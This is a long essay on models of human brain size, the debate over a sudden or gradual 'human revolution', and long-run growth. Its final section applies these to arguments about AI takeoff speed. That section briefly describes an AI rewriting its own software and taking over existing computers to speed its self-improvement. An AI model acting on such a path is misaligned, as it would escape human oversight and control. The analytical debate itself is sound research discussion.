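González-Forero and Gardner varied the share of each challenge in steps of ten percentage points, giving 286 mixtures. They also tried two ways for skill to affect success and three ways for partners' skills to combine. The best match for modern humans had 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative, 10% between groups and none between individuals. This mixture gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with 1.31 in the average woman, and the combined error for brain and body was about 3%. *Nature* later issued two corrections to the paper. The *Author Correction* (2019) only reworded a funding acknowledgement, and the version with both corrections reports the same mixture.

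The percentages, 60% for ecology and 30% for cooperation, are how often an individual faces each kind of challenge, not how much of the brain's growth each one caused. With ecological challenges alone, the model produces a Neanderthal-sized brain of about 1.5 kilograms. Adding cooperation shrinks it to the size of a modern human's.

The ecological and cooperative shares can change somewhat without spoiling the match, but even a small change in the share of competition usually spoils it. With other mixtures, the model also matched five earlier species of *Homo*, and the ecological share tended to be higher for later species. The model did much worse on *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo naledi* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, with errors of 14 to 24%. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that these species need different values for the quantities the model held fixed.

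### Partners and rivals

Cooperation shrinks brains in the model because it lets individuals rely on one another's skills. Suppose two partners have 4 terabytes of skill each, and their joint skill is the geometric mean of the two. If one had only 3 terabytes, her success would fall from 91% to 84% when she worked alone, but only to 87% when she worked with her partner. Maintaining a terabyte takes 0.32 kilograms of brain and 100 megajoules a year, or about 65 kilocalories a day. Saving that energy benefits her more when her partner makes up part of the loss. Everyone has the same incentive, so brains become smaller throughout the population.

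González-Forero and Gardner find some support for this in mole rats. Of these, naked mole rats are the most specialised for breeding cooperatively and have the smallest brains for their size. But mammals whose young receive care from others besides the mother tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner reply that such care ends when the young grow up, so it doesn't let adults rely on one another.

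The model leaves out two reasons why cooperation might reward a larger brain. Its females can't choose their partners, so they can't exclude poor ones as they would in Moll and Tomasello's account. Partners also aren't close relatives, so a female who lets her partner down does not harm her own kin.

Rivals create the opposite incentive. A female with one more terabyte than her rival succeeds 65% of the time instead of 50%. Once rivals catch up, everyone is back to 50%, but each now needs an extra 100 megajoules a year. If this continues, a female may do better by growing less and reproducing early. In some runs with frequent competition between groups and a lot of cooperation, brain size rose and fell in cycles or collapsed to zero. These runs were steps in the search for a stable strategy, so they show that the competition reached no stable outcome, but they don't trace what would happen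 over generations. Competition between individuals could favour larger brains when learning continued to bring benefits, but the bodies were then too small to be human.

This is evidence against an arms race over food between individuals of the same age. Other versions of the social view could still be right, because individuals may also compete for mates, allies or safety, which the model leaves out. González-Forero acknowledges that it also omits how people manipulate information and manage relationships. He adds that it reproduces human brain and body sizes without these factors. They therefore weren't needed in the model, but they may still have played a part in history.

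### When learning keeps paying off

In the model, human-sized brains and bodies evolve only if the returns to learning diminish weakly. The values González-Forero and Gardner used give the following success rates at ecological challenges, excluding help from the mother.

| Skill gained since birth | Strongly diminishing returns | Weakly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 47% |
| 1 terabyte | 73% | 61% |
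| 2 terabytes | 82% | 74% |
| 3 terabytes | 87% | 84% |
| 4 terabytes | 90% | 91% |

Both columns end at about the same level. With strongly diminishing returns, most of the improvement comes from the first terabyte, and the last two terabytes together add only 8 percentage points. With weakly diminishing returns, the last two add 16, so a brain that can hold them is worth growing. When all challenges are ecological, strongly diminishing returns produce brains and bodies about the size of late *Homo erectus*, and weakly diminishing returns produce Neanderthal sizes.

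González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept learning worthwhile. A child who had to discover everything alone would soon run out of useful things that were easy to find. If other people already know a great deal, she can keep learning from them, especially if they teach her or can explain what they know in words. This fits the cultural view well, but it is an interpretation of a curve, and the model's equations include no teachers, language or stock of knowledge. Knowledge accumulates in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, but that simulation does not predict brain size in kilograms.

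### Growth without direct selection on brain size

The 2018 calculations gave only the brain and body sizes at which evolution would settle. In his 2024 extension, González-Forero also modelled how they evolved towards those sizes. He first evolved a population with brains and bodies of australopithecine size, then switched to the conditions that fit modern humans, with a much smaller share of cooperative challenges, a larger share of ecological ones and weakly diminishing returns. Adult brains immediately reached about 0.6 kilograms, close to those of *Homo habilis*, because the same genes produced different growth under the new conditions. Brains then evolved to about 1.3 kilograms, while bodies evolved from about 30 to 50 kilograms. Females became fertile later but were more fertile as adults.

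Selection in this model directly favours only follicles, but it can also enlarge the brain. Suppose a mutation makes a girl put slightly more energy into brain growth. She has less energy for follicles while she is young, but her larger brain lets her learn more and obtain more food, so she has more energy to grow a larger body and, later, more follicles. She has more children, and they inherit the mutation. Brain size and the number of follicles later in life are correlated because the same inherited change in growth increases both.

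In González-Forero's equation, the change in brain size at age *a* is

Δ*b*(*a*) = *ι* Σ *L*(*a*, *j*) *s*(*j*)

The sum runs over every age *j*. The strength of selection for more follicles at age *j* is *s*(*j*), and *L*(*a*, *j*) measures how strongly inherited changes affect brain size at age *a* and follicle count at age *j* together. The supply of new mutations sets *ι*. If *L* is zero at all ages, brain size doesn't evolve. Early in the run, brain size at age 20 correlated negatively with follicle count at age 6 and positively with follicle count at age 30. Selection is weaker at later ages because fewer females survive to them, but the positive correlation with late follicle count was strong enough for brain size to increase.

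The model shows no direct selection on brain size because of how it defines fitness. A female's number of offspring depends only on her follicles, and being cleverer doesn't help her avoid predators or keep her children alive. A larger brain still benefits her, because it brings in food that she turns into offspring. González-Forero also calculated total selection, which includes such indirect effects, and at first it favoured larger brains at every age. The lack of direct selection challenges an earlier study by Mark Grabowski, which concluded that selection must have acted directly on brain size. Grabowski had assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that genetic correlations stayed the same.

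The outcome also depended on where evolution started. Under the conditions fitted to modern humans, a population whose ancestors could grow large bodies evolved human-sized brains. When González-Forero started with a different set of genes, the brain disappeared and females reproduced briefly while young. That second population did evolve large brains when it faced only ecological challenges. Similar conditions might therefore enlarge brains in one lineage and not in another. But the model is meant to explain only human brain size, and McElreath cautions that it is unclear what its results mean for the evolution of intelligence in other species.

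### How much a good fit proves

For each species, González-Forero and Gardner had to match two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. They could adjust three independent shares of challenges (the fourth makes up the rest), the returns to learning and the way partners combined their skills. With that much freedom, a close match is weak evidence that the species faced the best-fitting mixture. The three poor fits show that the model can't match every species, which counts in its favour. The 2018 version also matched the timing of human childhood, adolescence and adulthood well, though it fitted early brain growth less closely. This further check is not fully independent, because human growth had guided the choice of the uncertain values.

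The 2024 version was less accurate about growth. Its females grew more slowly than real girls and began to menstruate before their last growth spurt rather than after it, as real girls do. Its timescale is also weak evidence about the fossil record. If each mutation takes 500 generations to spread, the evolutionary growth lasts about 3.4 million years, which seems realistic. But when González-Forero halved the age intervals in his calculation, evolution took twice as long to reach the same result. The slow pace depends on the assumption that mutations have tiny effects and spread one at a time, so it doesn't show that a single change in conditions could sustain millions of years of growth in real hominins. The same assumption leads to an example population of 2.8 billion, which he calls unrealistically large.

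Both models include only females who reproduce by cloning themselves, so they leave out the genetic shuffling of sexual reproduction and males' competition for mates, which might favour different skills. Children can get help from their mothers but don't learn from older people, though children in every human society do. Partners and rivals are all the same age, so the models also leave out the benefit a young hunter gets from an older, more experienced partner.

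González-Forero proposes finding out which causes operated by estimating how well many versions of the model fit the evidence. That was impractical in 2018, when a single run took about three days and 100,000 runs would have taken some 800 years. A run of the 2024 version takes about four minutes, so 100,000 runs would take about nine months.

### Energy, ecology and culture

Energy strongly constrains brain size in these models. With only ecological challenges and weakly diminishing returns, the predicted adult brain is 1.54 kilograms if brain tissue uses 310 megajoules per kilogram a year, and 1.28 kilograms if it uses 370. The whole brain uses about 475 megajoules a year in both cases, so its size is almost inversely proportional to the energy used per kilogram. Even so, hominins in the model could feed larger brains without any fall in energy use per kilogram, because their skills brought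 in more food.

The models do not test whether a better diet or a smaller gut also helped. They include the gut in "everything else" and fix the maximum energy available to a body of a given size, though meat or cooking might have raised that maximum.

Ecology drives brain growth in the model because food is hard to get without skill. If getting food became half as difficult, an unskilled female would succeed 63% of the time instead of 47%, and one with 4 terabytes of skills would succeed 95% instead of 91%. Her skills would then add 32 percentage points instead of 44, so she would gain less from a large brain. A change that only made food easier to find would therefore work against brain growth. Brains also fail to grow if getting food is so difficult that even skilled females get too little. The environment that most favours brain growth has plenty of food that is hard to get without skill.

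Culture could explain the weakly diminishing returns that human-sized brains require, but so could an environment that offered a long series of foods, each harder to get than the last, or changes in the brain that made difficult skills easier to learn. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how quickly people get better at obtaining food as they learn, and how much of that improvement depends on other people. McElreath points out that few measurements exist even of how fast skills increase with age.

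## Whether the change was sudden or gradual

If learning remained worthwhile because other people knew more and more, human ability could have risen slowly for hundreds of thousands of years. Or it could have stayed low until some condition passed a critical value, and then risen quickly. Archaeologists have debated this mostly for the period around 50,000 years ago. The debate is hard to settle because steady growth can look sudden in hindsight and most of what people made has rotted.

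### A revolution 50,000 years ago

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, is the best-known defender of a sudden change. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, Klein (1995) argued that the first Africans who looked modern still behaved much as Neanderthals did, and that many things then changed together between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Stone tools became more varied and began to differ by region and change quickly. People shaped bone, ivory and shell into standard points, awls and needles. They made undoubted art, dug elaborate graves, fished, carried good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres, and settled the coldest parts of Eurasia.

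Klein thought the simplest explanation was a change in the brain. By 2000 he was proposing a genetic mutation, in an article excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006). Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* reports that he suggested the mutation may have produced modern spoken language. This would explain why people spread out of Africa and replaced the Neanderthals soon afterwards. It would not strictly be a phase change, though, because the cause, a mutation, is also sudden.

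Klein acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that brains had reached roughly their present size long before, so any later change must have been internal, and skulls reveal very little about that. Genetic evidence could help, but the population argument for the age of language counts against a mutation this late. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* also discusses whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it.

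### Earlier finds in Africa

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that Klein's side had paid too much attention to Europe. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare, they found blades, bone tools, pigments, decoration, long-distance trade and the use of fish and shellfish in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. The finds came from sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had developed these tools and practices gradually, beginning 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, and later took them to other continents. The change would then look sudden in Europe because they arrived there as a nearly complete set.

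Klein accepted claims of early art only when they rested on "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from deep, sealed layers. This standard guards against scratches that only look deliberate and beads that have slipped down from a younger layer, but it also excludes any tradition that was rare or brief.

Finds since then have favoured McBrearty and Brooks. Three papers from 2018, discussed in The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't*, gave earlier dates for advanced behaviour in Africa. They describe Olorgesailie in Kenya, where toolmakers around 300,000 years ago used pigments and obtained obsidian from tens of kilometres away. In 2021, archaeologists reported more than 30 shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco, most of them at least 142,000 years old. In 2023, Larry Barham and colleagues described two interlocking logs at Kalambo Falls in Zambia that someone had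 notched about 476,000 years ago. In 2025, Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues reported that hominins at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania regularly shaped bone into tools 1.5 million years ago.

These finds rule out a single starting date for everything on Klein's list, but they don't show a steady increase either. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and often didn't last. They see no direct link between these innovations and a change in the brain. In their view, people with similar abilities used them differently, depending partly on how large and well connected their populations were.

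### Population density

In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that population density explained the timing. They extended Henrich's model, in which skill improves only above a critical population size, to a simulated landscape of many small groups. Denser settlement and more migration had much the same effect as a larger group, because they gave learners more people to copy. Powell and colleagues then used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had 45,000 years ago. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it by about 100,000 years ago, around the time ornaments and engravings became more common there.

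This explanation describes a phase change, since skill rises sharply when a smoothly growing population passes a threshold. It also explains why innovations could vanish if the population shrank or broke up. But genes give only a rough estimate of how many people lived in a region, and nobody has measured the threshold for these objects.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for a much older change. They compared stone tools by counting how many of 33 possible steps were needed to make them, such as striking with a hard stone, turning the core (the lump that flakes come off) or trimming an edge by pressure. Repeated steps count only once. The oldest known method, from Lomekwi in Kenya, has two steps: resting a stone on an anvil and hitting it with a hammerstone. ScienceAlert's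 *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million* gives the sample as 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

Paige and Perreault used other primates' tools and experiments to estimate what hominins could do without cumulative culture. Paige explains the main baselines in an earlier version of the analysis, in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022). Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and anvil use two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, use up to six to make and maintain a brush-tipped probe for catching termites, including splitting the stem and fraying its end. In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, a toolmaker struck flakes from randomly chosen places, without planning the final shape, and produced cores that would count as taking five steps to make.

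Untrained people can also reinvent simple techniques on their own, as William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Claudio Tennie showed in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022). This makes the earliest tools weak evidence of copying. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest hominins had lost the ability to make stone tools. But if individuals could reinvent the techniques, the record could be continuous without a long chain of teachers and learners.

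The table combines the ranges from ScienceAlert and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Years ago | Steps | Compared with the baselines (1 to 6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 | Within them |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Mostly within them |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Often far above them |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also dates the first evidence of cumulative culture to this broad period, because people today struggle to learn to make some of its tools just by watching. Paige had earlier dated the first tools above the baselines to 1.8 million years ago, because a method from Nyabusosi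 in Uganda had seven steps, one more than the termite probe.

There is no sign of a further jump with our own species. In Paige's data, Neanderthals and their close relatives used 9 to 13 steps (median 10.5), while *Homo sapiens* before farming used 7 to 15 (median 10). The comparison is rough because it covers only 17 sequences.

Paige also estimated when new records for complexity began to come faster. Assuming that the rate changed once, he found a 90% probability that it changed between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. But 44 of his 56 sequences were less than 770,000 years old. When he allowed for measurement errors and sampled recent sites as thinly as older ones, the interval ran from 3.39 million years ago to the present. That test was severe, because it kept only about three recent sequences at a time, and the most likely dates still fell within the last million years. Even so, the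 data can't show when the rate changed, or whether it changed at all, since the analysis assumed that it did.

The size of the rise also depends on the definition of complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* emphasises how much the parts of a skill depend on one another. By its count, striking a flake involved four nested levels of action in the earliest widespread stone-tool industry and six in the late Acheulean, the last phase of handaxe-making.

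### Edges, distances and smaller tools

Ben-Dor and Barkai show that different measures of technology didn't rise together, although they might be expected to if human ability had jumped once. The length of cutting edge per unit weight of stone had levelled off by the time of the Neanderthals, while the number of manufacturing steps kept rising. Blades became narrower and thinner from the Middle Pleistocene to recent times, and did so fastest after this ratio had stopped improving. Small blades are useful mainly as parts of tools with handles or shafts, which suggests that people were improving the whole tool rather than the stone alone.

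The longest distance that people moved stone rose about a hundredfold, from local sources in the early period to several hundred kilometres around 20,000 years ago. This figure comes from only six studies in different regions. A maximum also tends to rise when archaeologists examine more stones, and stone can travel far by trade without anyone making the whole journey.

Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that a single pressure could still have caused all these changes, because some responses are harder or slower than others. If so, a sharp rise in one measure may show only that people had started to improve a different part of their technology. Most of these measures also have too few well-dated figures to test whether they followed a trend or a random walk.

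### What has rotted and where people have dug

A jump in the record can also come from differences in preservation. The oldest wooden spears survive because they lay in waterlogged ground in northern Europe, so hominins in Africa may have made similar ones much earlier. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi makes the same point about ropes and nets in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) examined the belongings of three living African forager groups and found that these objects would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. An archaeologist who had only the surviving objects might wrongly conclude that the people lacked modern minds.

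Uneven digging has a similar effect. Suppose that in every period, one site in ten contains a complicated tool. The chance of finding none is 0.9^12, or 28%, at 12 old sites, but 0.9^44, or 1%, at 44 recent sites. Archaeologists could easily see a jump when nothing had changed. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, warn that their data include no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa. The data also don't record how many objects each site yielded, which matters because rare techniques may appear only in large collections.

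The same gaps can hide a real jump. If people suddenly became much better at making nets, baskets or boats, their stone tools might have stayed the same.

### How steady growth can look like a jump

Even a perfect record can mislead. Suppose that the number of things a population can make doubles every 50,000 years, beginning with one.

| Years ago | Things the population can make |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 |
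| 400,000 | 4 |
| 300,000 | 16 |
| 200,000 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 256 |
| 50,000 | 512 |
| Today | 1,024 |

On an ordinary graph, the line stays close to zero for most of its length and then rises steeply. Half of the total increase comes in the last 50,000 years, though the growth rate never changes. Someone looking back from 200,000 years ago would also have seen half of the increase up to then in the previous 50,000 years, and would have dated the revolution to that period.

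Preservation alone could produce the same curve. If people made the same number of objects in every period but half of the surviving objects disappeared every 50,000 years, each period would have left twice as many objects as the period 50,000 years before it.

Plotting the logarithm of the number makes steady growth easy to recognise, because each doubling has the same height and the graph is a straight line. Steady loss also gives a straight line, so straightness alone doesn't distinguish growth from loss.

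### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for changes in the growth rate of world output. He fitted curves to estimates covering two million years, relying on population figures for the distant past. Three modes of steady growth fitted well, with output doubling every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The last figure is the rate that his fitted curve approaches. The world economy has never doubled that fast, and has recently taken closer to 20 years.

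The foraging figure comes from a widely used set of population estimates whose early numbers are educated guesses. They give 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings, or one every 198,000 years. Forager populations can grow much faster than that. In 2016, Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used radiocarbon dates to estimate that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado had increased by about 0.04% a year for thousands of years, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Early European farming populations grew at a similar rate. The long-run average for foragers is probably so low because their populations repeatedly grew and collapsed.

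Growth can also change speed without a new cause at that moment. Suppose there are 4 million foragers, whose numbers stay level, and 4,000 farmers, whose numbers double every 900 years. After 6,300 years, the farmers number 512,000 and the total population has risen by only 13%. After another 2,700 years, farmers outnumber foragers and the total is growing quickly. Someone who looked for a cause only at the time when growth sped up could easily miss farming, which began thousands of years earlier.

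### Feedback between people and ideas

Michael Kremer, also an economist, explained the acceleration without separate modes in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population produces more useful ideas. In a poor society, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to population *P*, then

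d*P*/d*t* = *kP*²

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. Real populations stop following the equation before then, but until they do, growth becomes explosive without any threshold or change in the rule.

Kremer found that through most of history, population generally grew faster when it was larger. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, the same order as their land areas. This fits the idea that larger regions had more inventors, but the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Kremer's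 fuller model allows for this by assuming that families have fewer children as they become rich.

### Telling a phase change from compounding

On a logarithmic graph, steady compounding gives a straight line, and Kremer's feedback gives a curve that steepens smoothly as population grows. A phase change should produce a sharper bend than Kremer's curve, even though the condition behind it changes smoothly. To identify one, researchers need comparable measurements from before and after the bend, corrected for lost evidence, and a separate record of the condition. Data from several populations that crossed the critical value at different dates would also help. If the condition is the cause, these populations should change at about the same value, and some may lose ability if the condition falls back below it.

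The changes around 50,000 years ago don't meet this test, because their supposed parts appeared at different times. The rise in toolmaking steps after 600,000 years ago might be a real bend in the trend, but the older sample is small and no separate record shows what changed. The fossil brain series has statistically detectable changes in growth rate, but here too no condition has been identified. Powell, Shennan and Thomas propose a condition, but their estimates of it are too uncertain to show that different regions crossed the same threshold.

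Farming comes closer to a sudden change. In Kremer's data, the world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. The doubling time therefore fell from about 15,500 years to 1,350, an elevenfold increase in the growth rate, although the average population had only about doubled. Kremer's feedback between population and growth would alone predict roughly a twofold increase. But if the population in 5000 BC was 10 million, the doubling times would be about 3,800 and 4,100 years, and the acceleration would disappear.

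Cemeteries provide better evidence. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel arranged them by how long farming had been present in each area and found that the share of young skeletons rose after it arrived, a sign that women were having more children. Farming reached different areas at different times, so this pattern links the rise to farming rather than to a particular date. It supports a real change in how populations grew, even if Zahid and colleagues are right that growth over thousands of years was no faster. It is less clear whether this was a phase change. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the unstable climate of the ice age had made farming impossible. That climate ended abruptly, and a sudden response to its end would not require a phase change.

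Industrialisation is the best measured of these transitions. In earlier societies, better technology had mostly led to larger populations, but in the nineteenth century income per person began to rise persistently in one country after another. Economies were behaving differently as well as growing faster, and gaps in the surviving evidence can't explain the change. But growth in Britain took generations to accelerate, and in Hanson's own fit the move to industry is smoother than the move to farming. Economic historians also disagree about whether coal, high wages, science or institutions mattered most, so there is no agreed condition to test for a threshold.

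## What the human case is said to show about machine intelligence

Nobody has established which condition, if any, caused human ability to jump, but writers commonly cite the gap between people and chimpanzees in arguments about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect takeoff to last years and give plenty of warning. Others think it could be over in days, because a modest change to an ape once produced a species that landed on the Moon.

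### From a bigger brain to a fast takeoff

The argument for a fast takeoff has four steps:

1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with few known differences in design.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
3. Small gains in scale or design can therefore bring vast gains in power.
4. AI will pass through the same range of ability, so it will make a similar leap.

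The most detailed version is in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attaches little importance to brain size itself. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an australopithecine into a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in the brain's design.

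That inference depends on how fast selection could enlarge a brain. By Gingerich's figures, the whole increase could have happened in a few thousand years. But at the strength of selection that Du and colleagues assumed, a fourfold increase takes about 2.2 million years, roughly as long as the actual growth took. Size may therefore have mattered more than Yudkowsky allows.

If a threefold difference in brain size explains the gap in intelligence between apes and humans, AI might make a similar gain from one model to the next, because developers can build larger models. Under a common rule for training language models, the amount of training data should grow in proportion to the model's size, so a model three times as large needs about nine times as much computation. Developers have made larger increases than that between successive models.

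Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, so scientists work with much the same neurons as foragers did. He argues that an AI could use its intelligence to improve its own software, and the improved version could do the same.

He uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain what is at stake. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to *k* further neutrons. As with *R* for words and skills, the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above. At *k* = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because some neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would improve slowly if it had to wait for new chip factories, but could improve faster if it could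 rewrite its software or take over existing computers.

A simple formula shows why the human record might matter here. Suppose that ability *I* depends on the total design work done so far, *W*, as *I* = *W*^*p*. Natural selection does this work from outside, at a rate that doesn't depend on how clever the animal is. If an AI does its own design work at a rate equal to its ability, then

d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*p*

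When *p* is 1/2, ability rises by the same amount in each period. When *p* is 1 it grows exponentially, and when *p* is 2 it becomes infinite in a finite time, as population does in Kremer's equation.

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution points to a *p* of at least 1, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that evolution would have stalled if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before. A mutation that raises an individual's number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln *N* / *s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes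 87,500 generations, or more than two million years.

This is a good argument that the benefits to the animal did not fall steeply, but it is less convincing about ability. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably focused more and more on brains, so steady progress could have come from increasing selection pressure. He also accepts that competition for mates may have rewarded small differences in intelligence out of proportion to their practical use. He describes the growth of brain size as steady or somewhat accelerating, whereas Gingerich found a plateau of 800,000 years in the middle of it.

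The energy view weakens another of Yudkowsky's inferences. A better-designed brain could have shrunk and done the same thinking with less energy, but hominin brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in design had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Richer food could also explain the growth, because it would have made a larger brain easier to support even if the design had not improved.

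### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for a slow takeoff, though one still faster than any growth in history. He expects world output to double over some four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it comes first and already has large effects.

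Chimpanzees look like an exception to gradual progress, since they are only slightly less capable than humans but have had almost no effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting them for technology, science or culture. Selection doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture could therefore have gone unselected for millions of years. Once such skills became advantageous, they improved quickly. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

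Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the point with a physics student who has to learn abstract algebra to study relativity. The student learns it quickly because of all the physics they have already studied. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on physics until then.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. In his opening commentary, Yudkowsky argues that the human case shows something about intelligence regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an ape, and the resulting species could master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of its ancestors had faced. He concludes that some small design changes must improve ability in many fields at once: "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the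 other side." AI researchers might make such a change too.

He also denies that a system with most of the necessary parts will have most of the effect. He says AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in how well computers played. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain's design, but they have had far less than 10% of our impact.

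These replies show that a leap is possible, but not that one is likely when developers keep testing for the ability in question. The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out the extinct species in between, and without them even a gradual rise would look like a leap. *Homo erectus* spread from Africa to Indonesia, and Neanderthals hunted large animals in ice-age Europe. *Homo sapiens* had brains of modern size for most of 300,000 years but still numbered only about 4 million when farming began. A species with 95% of the abilities of those pre-farming humans could well have had 10% of their impact.

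The fourth step of the argument is doubtful as well, because AI may not pass through the same stages. In 2013 Yudkowsky reasoned that he would be astonished if engineers, having taken 80 years to build an AI as clever as *Homo erectus*, needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees and humans share nearly all their brain structures, so he thought that building an ape's mind would be most of the work of building a human one. But by 2021 he was describing systems that developed in a different order. He said that GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a program that learned to play games, were shallower than a chimpanzee, yet could do many things that no chimpanzee can. If AI never has a *Homo erectus* stage, the time evolution took to get from there to us is a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance.

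### Whether a simple change would have given apes culture

Christiano's reply works only if evolution really did miss an opportunity. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. By simple changes, he explained later, he meant ones that moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce in about 100,000 years. He considered three reasons why other species lack advanced cultural skills, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

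- **Evolution did not select for them (45%).** Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, listeners risk being deceived, and a speaker who gives away useful knowledge may get nothing back. This is the explanation that fits Christiano's argument. Ngo doubts it somewhat because other kinds of helpful behaviour evolved despite similar problems, probably by starting among relatives.
- **They are of little use without other abilities (40%).** If each learner copies a skill successfully 90% of the time, a chain of learners will include 10 people on average before the skill is lost. At 95% it will include 20. Better memory or social skills could therefore make culture far more valuable within a short time.
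- **They are too complicated to evolve without other abilities (15%).** Infants' ability to learn a language, for example, may depend on a great deal of earlier selection for general intelligence.

The last two explanations favour a fast takeoff even if developers try to make useful systems all along. A skill that had been worthless or unattainable could suddenly become valuable once the abilities it depends on were in place.

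Ngo also gave only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. For example, many AI researchers dismissed neural networks, now the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A late discovery may have a larger effect because computers have improved in the meantime. If performance is the quality of a method multiplied by the computing power available, doubling the quality from 1 to 2 adds 1 unit of performance when computing power is 1 and 100 units when it is 100. Developers may also train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to others. Like evolution, they would then be producing abilities they had not directly selected for.

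Shah objected that overlooking a good idea is not the same as aiming at something else. He argued that even rather incompetent developers would make fairly smooth progress if they always kept the most useful systems. This is persuasive when improvements are small and frequent, but it doesn't address the case where everyone misses a large one for years. Ngo mentions a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. People can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an incomplete system is still useful, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. He shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and his percentages are rough guesses.

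### Culture as a gain that happens once

The economist Robin Hanson, whose growth modes describe how world output sped up, has debated takeoff with Yudkowsky since 2008. Hanson attributes human success largely to culture and expects AI to speed up the whole economy, without any single system suddenly pulling ahead. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that world output would eventually take between a month and a year to double. That growth would come from many people and machines trading and building on one another's work.

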